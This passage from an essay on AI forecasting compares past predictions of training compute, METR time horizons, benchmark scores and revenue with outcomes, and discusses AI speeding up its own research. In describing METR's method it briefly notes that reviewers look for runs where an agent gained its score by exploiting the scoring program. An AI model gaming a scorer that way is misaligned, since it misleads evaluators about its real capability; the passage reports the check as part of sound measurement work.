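Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when companies would be able to afford the compute to train an AI that could transform the economy. The table compares the report's inputs for 2025 with the figures for Grok 4, and with the median forecasts for 2024 that superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record on short-term questions. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

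| The most expensive training run | Cotra, for 2025 | Superforecasters, for 2024 | Grok 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $35 million | $490 million |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Cotra's forecast of training compute, made five years ahead, came within about 25% of the largest known run. As with the BRICs' total in 2025, two errors offset each other: the run cost half as much as expected, and a dollar bought two and a half times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also rates the spending and price inputs as close. It attributes the report's late date for transformative AI mostly to a low estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and later estimates put at 200%. Cotra had written that she had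 spent the least time on this component.

Cotra assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double about every two years and compute would get cheaper at a similar pace. Together, these assumptions imply that the compute used in the largest run would grow less than twofold a year. That looks too slow now that AI companies' total compute spending is tripling or quadrupling every year, although the largest run may not be growing as fast as total spending.

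The superforecasters did much worse on compute. They forecast spending of $35 million on the largest training run in 2024, less than the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for a run in 2023, Hadshar reports. They expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, a rate similar to GDP growth in a fast-growing country. The experts in the tournament began with much higher figures but lowered them after discussion, and some participants argued that training costs had been stable. Across the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

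### GPT-5 and the runs that followed

The training compute of OpenAI's GPT models used to grow about a hundredfold with each full generation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Its final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's had six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this by a change in method. A company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and then on selected data and problems (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training usually took about 100 times more compute than post-training. The techniques behind "reasoning" models then made post-training so productive that a company could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pre-training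 and $2 million of the old post-training. With competitors ahead of it in coding, OpenAI had no time for the experiments and data collection needed to extend the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

Chips were also in short supply. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times GPT-4's scale, would have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He didn't expect a pre-training run of that size before 2027.

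OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and more of it went to experiments, so the company was not using less compute overall. By December 2025, the largest data centre could have done more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

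Epoch AI expected the pause to be short, for the same reason as in the share argument. Post-training compute was growing as fast as tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget matches it after eight months, and from then on it can grow only if total training compute grows too. Epoch AI therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

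That forecast is hard to score. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training its next big model at its new site in Abilene, Texas, according to *GPT 6*, but he gave no figure for compute. In May Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The available cost estimates suggest slower growth than the headline trend. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or roughly twofold a year. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised it about 65-fold.

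Either the largest training runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4, or the most expensive ones are missing from the data, or both. A slowdown in the last year or two would barely change a fit that starts in 2020. The growth rate of 5 times a year also describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute.

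## How extrapolations of AI capability have done

Most leading models after GPT-4 were far more capable but used only modestly more training compute. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of more than five hours. Compute alone is therefore a poor guide to what models can do, and many forecasters extrapolate capability directly, usually with METR's series.

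### From test results to a trend line

METR starts by timing people. It hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by exploiting the scoring program. For each model, METR fits the curve

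p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fit gives two numbers: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues). METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

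The second step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, using the models that were the best of their time. In March 2025 the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. On this line, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR revised the series. It enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the series. The doubling time over the whole record stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the oldest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

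METR's trend line became steeper when it changed its list of tasks, even though most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, which raised the projected growth over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

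### The 2025 line against later models

Someone who believed the original trend in March 2025 could have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubled its horizon every 196 days. The table compares that projection with METR's later estimates, using the revised figures, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

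| Model | Released | Seven-month line | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.4 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The line fell below the whole interval every time, though barely in o3's case. It reaches 12 hours in January 2027, almost a year after Opus 4.6 did. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, close to the 89-day doubling time that METR had fitted to models since 2024.

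On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, made a formal forecast of the horizon at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. Because recent growth looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. She had moved only part of the way from the old trend to the new one, and even the new trend turned out to be too slow.

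A quirk of the test could account for some of the acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Leading models crossed the easier range around 2024, when the trend steepened. But this can't explain the growth since February 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range and horizons kept doubling roughly every three months.

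### When the tasks run out

If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the test, its fitted success rate falls to 50% at a length where the test has few or no tasks, so the estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. METR estimated that 19 of the test's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval for its estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

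The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

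Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data can't rule this out.

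As its test ran out of hard tasks, METR also gathered evidence inside a developer. From August to October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to staffing and compute data, performance data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline already includes the faster growth since 2024, so the estimated doubling is a further acceleration.

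Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Benchmark scores aren't time horizons, but if horizons sped up in proportion, the difference between 1.4 and 2 would matter a lot for extrapolation. Horizons that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold in a year. At 1.4 times that pace they would grow about 55-fold, and at twice the pace about 300-fold.

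METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. This put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. That is a big revision to base on a few months of data from one company.

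In November METR also updated its public measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new test has much longer tasks than the old one, and some are open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment.

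### The S-curve of February 2026

On 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fitted the same data about as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

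They also fitted a model meant to explain the slowdown:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. The fit sets the constants γ₁ and γ₂ and the midpoints of the two curves. It puts the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning kept overall growth going after gains from the older methods had started to level off. The projection stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough.

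The next model overshot the curve by a wide margin, as Astral Codex Ten relates. METR added its first estimates after the paper's date on 20 February, for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. It put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than three times the simple curve's ceiling, and the bottom of the interval was above the ceiling too. METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling before the paper appeared. On 19 December it put Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15, at 289 minutes. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that estimate wouldn't have settled the matter.

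The seven-month line did hardly any better than the S-curve. For February 2026 the line gives 3.4 hours, and the S-curve, almost at its ceiling, gives a little over three. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, roughly three and a half times either figure. An exponential could be made steeper to fit that result, but a curve with a 200-minute ceiling could not reach it. The version of the S-curve with reasoning took longer to contradict, because it predicted a plateau only from the middle of the year. The growth that METR reported in November counts against that version too, although a few months after the predicted bend is early to judge.

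Ge and colleagues supported the S-curve by its average squared error, which was 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They measured error in minutes and fitted their curve to minimise it, whereas METR had minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon. Early models hardly count when error is measured in minutes. Being wrong by a factor of ten about a model with a one-minute horizon adds 81 to the total, whereas being wrong by 12% about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds more than 400. The fit therefore depended on a handful of models from late 2024 on. An exponential version of their two-part model had an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simpler exponential, so these differences reflect the fitting method at least as much as the shape of the curve.

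The last points in the data are also weak evidence for a bend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best model would have reached about 199 minutes by November, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured that model's horizon at 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411, so the shortfall of 26 minutes was far smaller than the measurement error.

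Ge and colleagues conceded most of this. They called continued exponential growth plausible, wrote that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. They left experts to judge whether another breakthrough like reasoning was likely. That was the right question, but the paper's midpoint dates looked much more precise than 15 noisy data points could support.

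Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined the same change in method with a better test, comparing how well each kind of curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, including the time horizon, progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Both analyses found that reasoning changed the trend. They differ on whether it was a boost that would soon run out, and results from the models released so far fit Epoch AI's reading better.

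### Eighteen months of forecasts

The time horizon is only one series, and it might have been unusually hard to forecast. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a range of predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The predictions included Todd's own, some of them made for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

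| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

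Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low, and most people's were even lower. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but models came close to that more than three years early. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

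The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Revenue is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how anyone designs a test. *AI 2027*, a scenario most readers thought extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading companies' combined revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. At that rate, the 1.7-fold gap is only about three months of growth. Todd reports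 that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

Some forecasts held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. One-year forecasts also did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, and the forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was about right. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters expected 62%, but models reached 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called that fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

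Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. That would have been sensible for a country, even generous, since only about 30% of a country's unusual growth carries over to the next decade. For AI, all of the recent speed-up carried over, and then growth sped up again. He also read benchmark scores on a linear scale. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points sees the first rise as a gain of two points, and so expects a score of 10% to be followed by 12%.

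These misses aren't independent. The benchmark scores, the time horizon and probably the revenue all rose because of the same improvements in the same few companies' models. Someone who failed to foresee the success of reasoning models would have forecast all of them too low, much as one financial crisis made years of growth forecasts too high. The record is clear evidence that forecasters missed one acceleration, but weaker evidence that they are always too cautious.

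### What the measures leave out

A trend line, even one that fits well, applies only to the test it was fitted to. When models have to answer without writing out their reasoning first, their time horizon has doubled only about once a year. That is 4-fold growth over two years, compared with 48-fold at the 131-day doubling time. METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons at very different levels. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

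A trend line also doesn't show what level of capability a given use requires. A company that needs 80% reliability has to use the shorter horizon measured at 80%. If that horizon is a fifth as long and grows at the same pace, it takes another 2.3 doublings to catch up, or about ten months at the 131-day rate. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tested did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

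Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference from figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the time horizons implied by benchmark trends were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 22 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer. But he had to convert Epoch AI's combined benchmark score into time horizons, and some of the gap could come from that conversion.

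Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when their measured horizons were only hours. The projects were very well specified, and the results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. A single horizon figure can therefore be too low for work that a program can check and much too high for work that needs human judgment.

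Many benchmark scores can't be used to calculate a meaningful growth rate. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a higher score shows which of two models is better but not how much better, because gaining one more point may take a small improvement or an enormous one. Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal steps. METR designed the time horizon to provide such a scale, in hours, and it comes closer than a percentage score does. But the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that its steps aren't all equal either.

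Extrapolation is least useful for tasks that AI can't do yet. Companies have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and a model can learn from millions of attempts. Tests also tend to use these kinds of tasks because they are easy to score. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

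If every model so far has scored zero on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. For example, the first useful evaluation designed by an AI could come from the next model or take years, and METR's chart of shorter, checkable tasks is little help in predicting which. Farmer and Lafond's study of technology costs has a similar gap, because it left out the 13 technologies that had shown no significant improvement. AI progress likewise looks more regular when a list includes only the abilities that have improved steadily and omits those that haven't improved at all.

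## Which lessons from national growth apply to AI

A lesson from national growth applies to AI only if the reason it holds for countries also holds for AI. Growth falls back toward the average because part of any boom is luck or passing circumstance, while convergence happens because poor countries copy rich ones. So one lesson can apply to AI when another doesn't. Whether a lesson applies can also differ between the compute that goes into models and what the models can do.

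### Averages need comparable cases

Pritchett and Summers had 142 countries, enough to estimate both the average growth rate and the share of above-average growth that carries over from one period to the next, but AI has only one frontier. Counting each leading company separately would not help much, because there are only a handful of them and they buy the same chips and adopt one another's methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. So few forecasts about human-level AI have resolved that nobody can check how reliable the forecasting methods are.

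The history of the compute trend allows a small test of shrinking a forecast toward an average. In 2018, OpenAI's figures implied that compute was growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. Suppose a forecaster had shrunk that toward an average of 1.4, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and kept a third of the excess (measured in logarithms). The forecast would have been 2.8 a year, and the actual factor was 4.2. After seven years, the shrunken forecast would have been too low by a factor of 17, and extrapolating the 2018 rate would have been too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

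Shrinking beat extrapolation, and about half of the excess growth carried over. But the same test on time horizons gives the opposite result, since all of the 2024 speed-up carried over and growth then sped up again. The two results disagree too much to establish what share of excess growth persists.

One could use technologies as the reference class instead of countries. Farmer and Lafond's results are consistent with each technology improving at its own steady rate, which suggests shrinking an AI trend's estimated growth rate very little toward the class average. The choice between countries and technologies therefore determines most of the forecast before any AI data are considered.

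### Catching up needs someone ahead

In the Goldman Sachs model, growth slows as a country's income approaches the American level. Frontier AI has no more advanced AI to catch up with, so the equation can't predict when AI progress should slow.

Catch-up growth, in which poorer countries grow faster by copying richer ones, applies much better to AI companies behind the frontier than to the leader. They can copy published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, or steal them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced model built soon, and maybe the model itself. Anthropic also seems to take copying seriously, since it told METR that it had redacted parts of an assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company well behind should therefore improve faster than the leader for a while, and slow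 down as it catches up.

The evidence from revenue is mixed. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at about 10 times. Anthropic's faster growth looked like catching up while it was much smaller than OpenAI, so it should have slowed as the gap closed. Instead, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. It then roughly doubled to $65 billion over the next six months, a pace of less than five times a year. This slowdown might be convergence or just the end of one exceptional quarter.

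Human experts could also be the equivalent of the leading country, because models learn from what people have written. Progress would then slow as models approached expert level. It hasn't slowed in mathematics and coding, probably because a computer can check the answers and models can learn from their own attempts. The argument is more plausible for work that only people can judge, where models have less to learn from besides human examples.

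### Factors with ceilings

Splitting a trend into factors and looking for limits works well for training compute. Run length, budgets and chip supply can all be measured, and each has a limit or at least a price. Sarma and colleagues also count compute trends among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. Even the forecasters who expect the fastest progress use this method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, before accounting for AI's help with research.

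For capability, the split gives

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

where software efficiency is how much further better methods make each operation go. Epoch AI's estimates are 5 times a year for training compute and 3 times for methods, or 2.3 and 1.6 doublings. Together that is 3.9 doublings a year. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5 times a year, the total would fall to 2.9 doublings, a drop of about a quarter. A large slowdown in compute would thus cause a noticeable but smaller slowdown in capability, provided software kept its pace.

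Software progress might not continue at its current pace if growth in compute slows. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests that much of the measured gain could come from a few changes that help mainly at larger training scales. It also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data. Software efficiency would then be like Soviet total factor productivity, whose sudden stop nobody could have predicted from the earlier accounts. No one has worked out how far software efficiency can improve.

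### Breaks, and errors that cancel

Trends in both national growth and AI can change speed abruptly. Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, and growth in capability sped up around 2024. Among very fast-growing countries, nearly all breaks were slowdowns, but the recent breaks in AI capability have been speedups. Pritchett and Summers's method would not detect either kind in the time-horizon series, which starts in 2019, because it needs at least eight years of data on each side of a break.

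With so little data, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but he argues that results from unreleased models rule this out. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow 48-fold in two years. Adding a one-time doubling makes that 96-fold, while doubling the pace makes it about 2,300-fold.

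Totals can hide errors in AI forecasts, as they did for the BRICs and in Cotra's 2020 forecast of training compute. They can also mislead about the pace of growth. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. Steady growth in each company can produce this acceleration in the total.

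Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one multiplies its revenue by 3.5 each year and the other by 10. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 6.8 in the first year, 8.3 in the second and 9.3 in the third. This growth accelerates because the faster company makes up more of the total each year, though each company's own growth rate stays constant. The combined growth factor can never exceed 10, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the acceleration.

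The method of combining predictions also affects the result. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, based on averages within categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%.

### Years or doublings

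China's economy was a little over five times as large in 2025 as in 2003, which is about 2.4 doublings. Training compute grows about fivefold in a year. At that rate, a four-year forecast covers more than nine doublings, so it is short in years but very long in doublings.

National booms can't be a guide to AI trends if one counts in doublings. The median episode of very fast growth lasted nine years, and an economy growing 7% a year doesn't quite double in that time. By that measure, the training-compute boom should have ended after about five months, but it has lasted more than 13 doublings. If we convert the 6% yearly chance of a drop into a chance per doubling, a trend has less than a one in 3,000 chance of lasting that long. Counted in years, the same 6% gives a six-year trend a 69% chance of having survived.

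Calendar time makes sense for things whose timing doesn't depend on AI's growth, such as recessions or the two years it takes to build a large data centre. It also seems to suit technology costs. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, the yearly shocks are roughly three quarters the size of the yearly improvement. Over four years, shocks alone make the forecast wrong by about 37% of the expected progress (in logarithms), for slow and fast technologies alike. But none of the 53 technologies in the sample improved as fast as training compute is growing.

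Limits on size, by contrast, depend on how many times a quantity doubles. Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, and eleven doublings would bring that to $1 trillion, however long they took. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year, they would take about six years. A forecaster should therefore use years to estimate the chance of an outside shock and doublings to measure the distance to a ceiling.

Some AI forecasters extrapolate trends against effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in compute automatically pushes their dates back. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a serious difficulty with using time horizons this way. People disagree about whether each further increase in effective compute should produce more doublings of the horizon than the last, and the answers lead to vastly different predictions. It is also unclear what horizon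 would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI may have a feedback loop that national growth has mostly lost. In growth models where ideas come from people, growth can accelerate if more output leads to more researchers. This roughly happened for much of history, when richer societies supported larger populations. The loop broke when birth rates in rich countries fell as incomes rose. An AI company can restore it by turning money and chips directly into research labour.

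The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-times speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

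They used several methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers:

| What they extended or assumed | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Recent pace of progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

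The first row is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on the feedback loop. If the recent pace is real and continues, their forecast is already 2027. But the four dates are far from independent, because they all rely heavily on evidence from one company. Lifland and colleagues also say the staff estimates may be too high.

I would be more cautious about the last row.

The observed speed-up was very unlikely under their model, which suggests that the model's structure may be wrong. They kept the model and discarded the simulations that didn't match the speed-up. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Goldman Sachs similarly adjusted its projections toward recent growth in 2011, which made them more accurate for China and India but less accurate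 for Brazil and Russia.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not see the redacted evidence, estimates how much AI must be helping for the pace of progress to double. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so the whole increase has to come from software, which must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 3.5 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the speedup in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the software figure, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times as much research labour.

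Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work, as Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy. Cotra guesses that the current boost to labour is around tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report informally. That boost would have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. The steeper trend is therefore more fragile than it looks on a chart, although better models do keep increasing the boost.

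Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own research for long through software alone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would keep accelerating its own research by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

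Their disagreement depends on how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which is the elasticity of substitution again. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works with the same kind of formula that Easterly and Fischer fitted to the Soviet Union:

pace of software progress = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is compute for experiments, L is research labour, both start at 1, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The equal weights are an assumption, but they reproduce Forethought's result. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is only about 30 when ρ is −0.2. This limit changes quickly with the elasticity.

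| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (Easterly and Fischer's Soviet estimate) | 1.6× |
| 0.75 (the estimate after Beare's correction) | 8× |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 32× |
| 1 | none |

The Soviet figures measure how well factories replaced workers, so they can't be used as an estimate for AI research. They do show that the elasticity is hard to measure, since economists with four decades of data still disagreed about it. If extra labour made software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, an elasticity below about 0.6 is impossible in this formula. The remaining values allow anything from a limit on the pace of software progress only a little above today's to no limit at all.

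Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks a doubling without a visible bottleneck refutes the most pessimistic views, but that compute could still become the constraint later. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

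### What to assume about an unexplained trend

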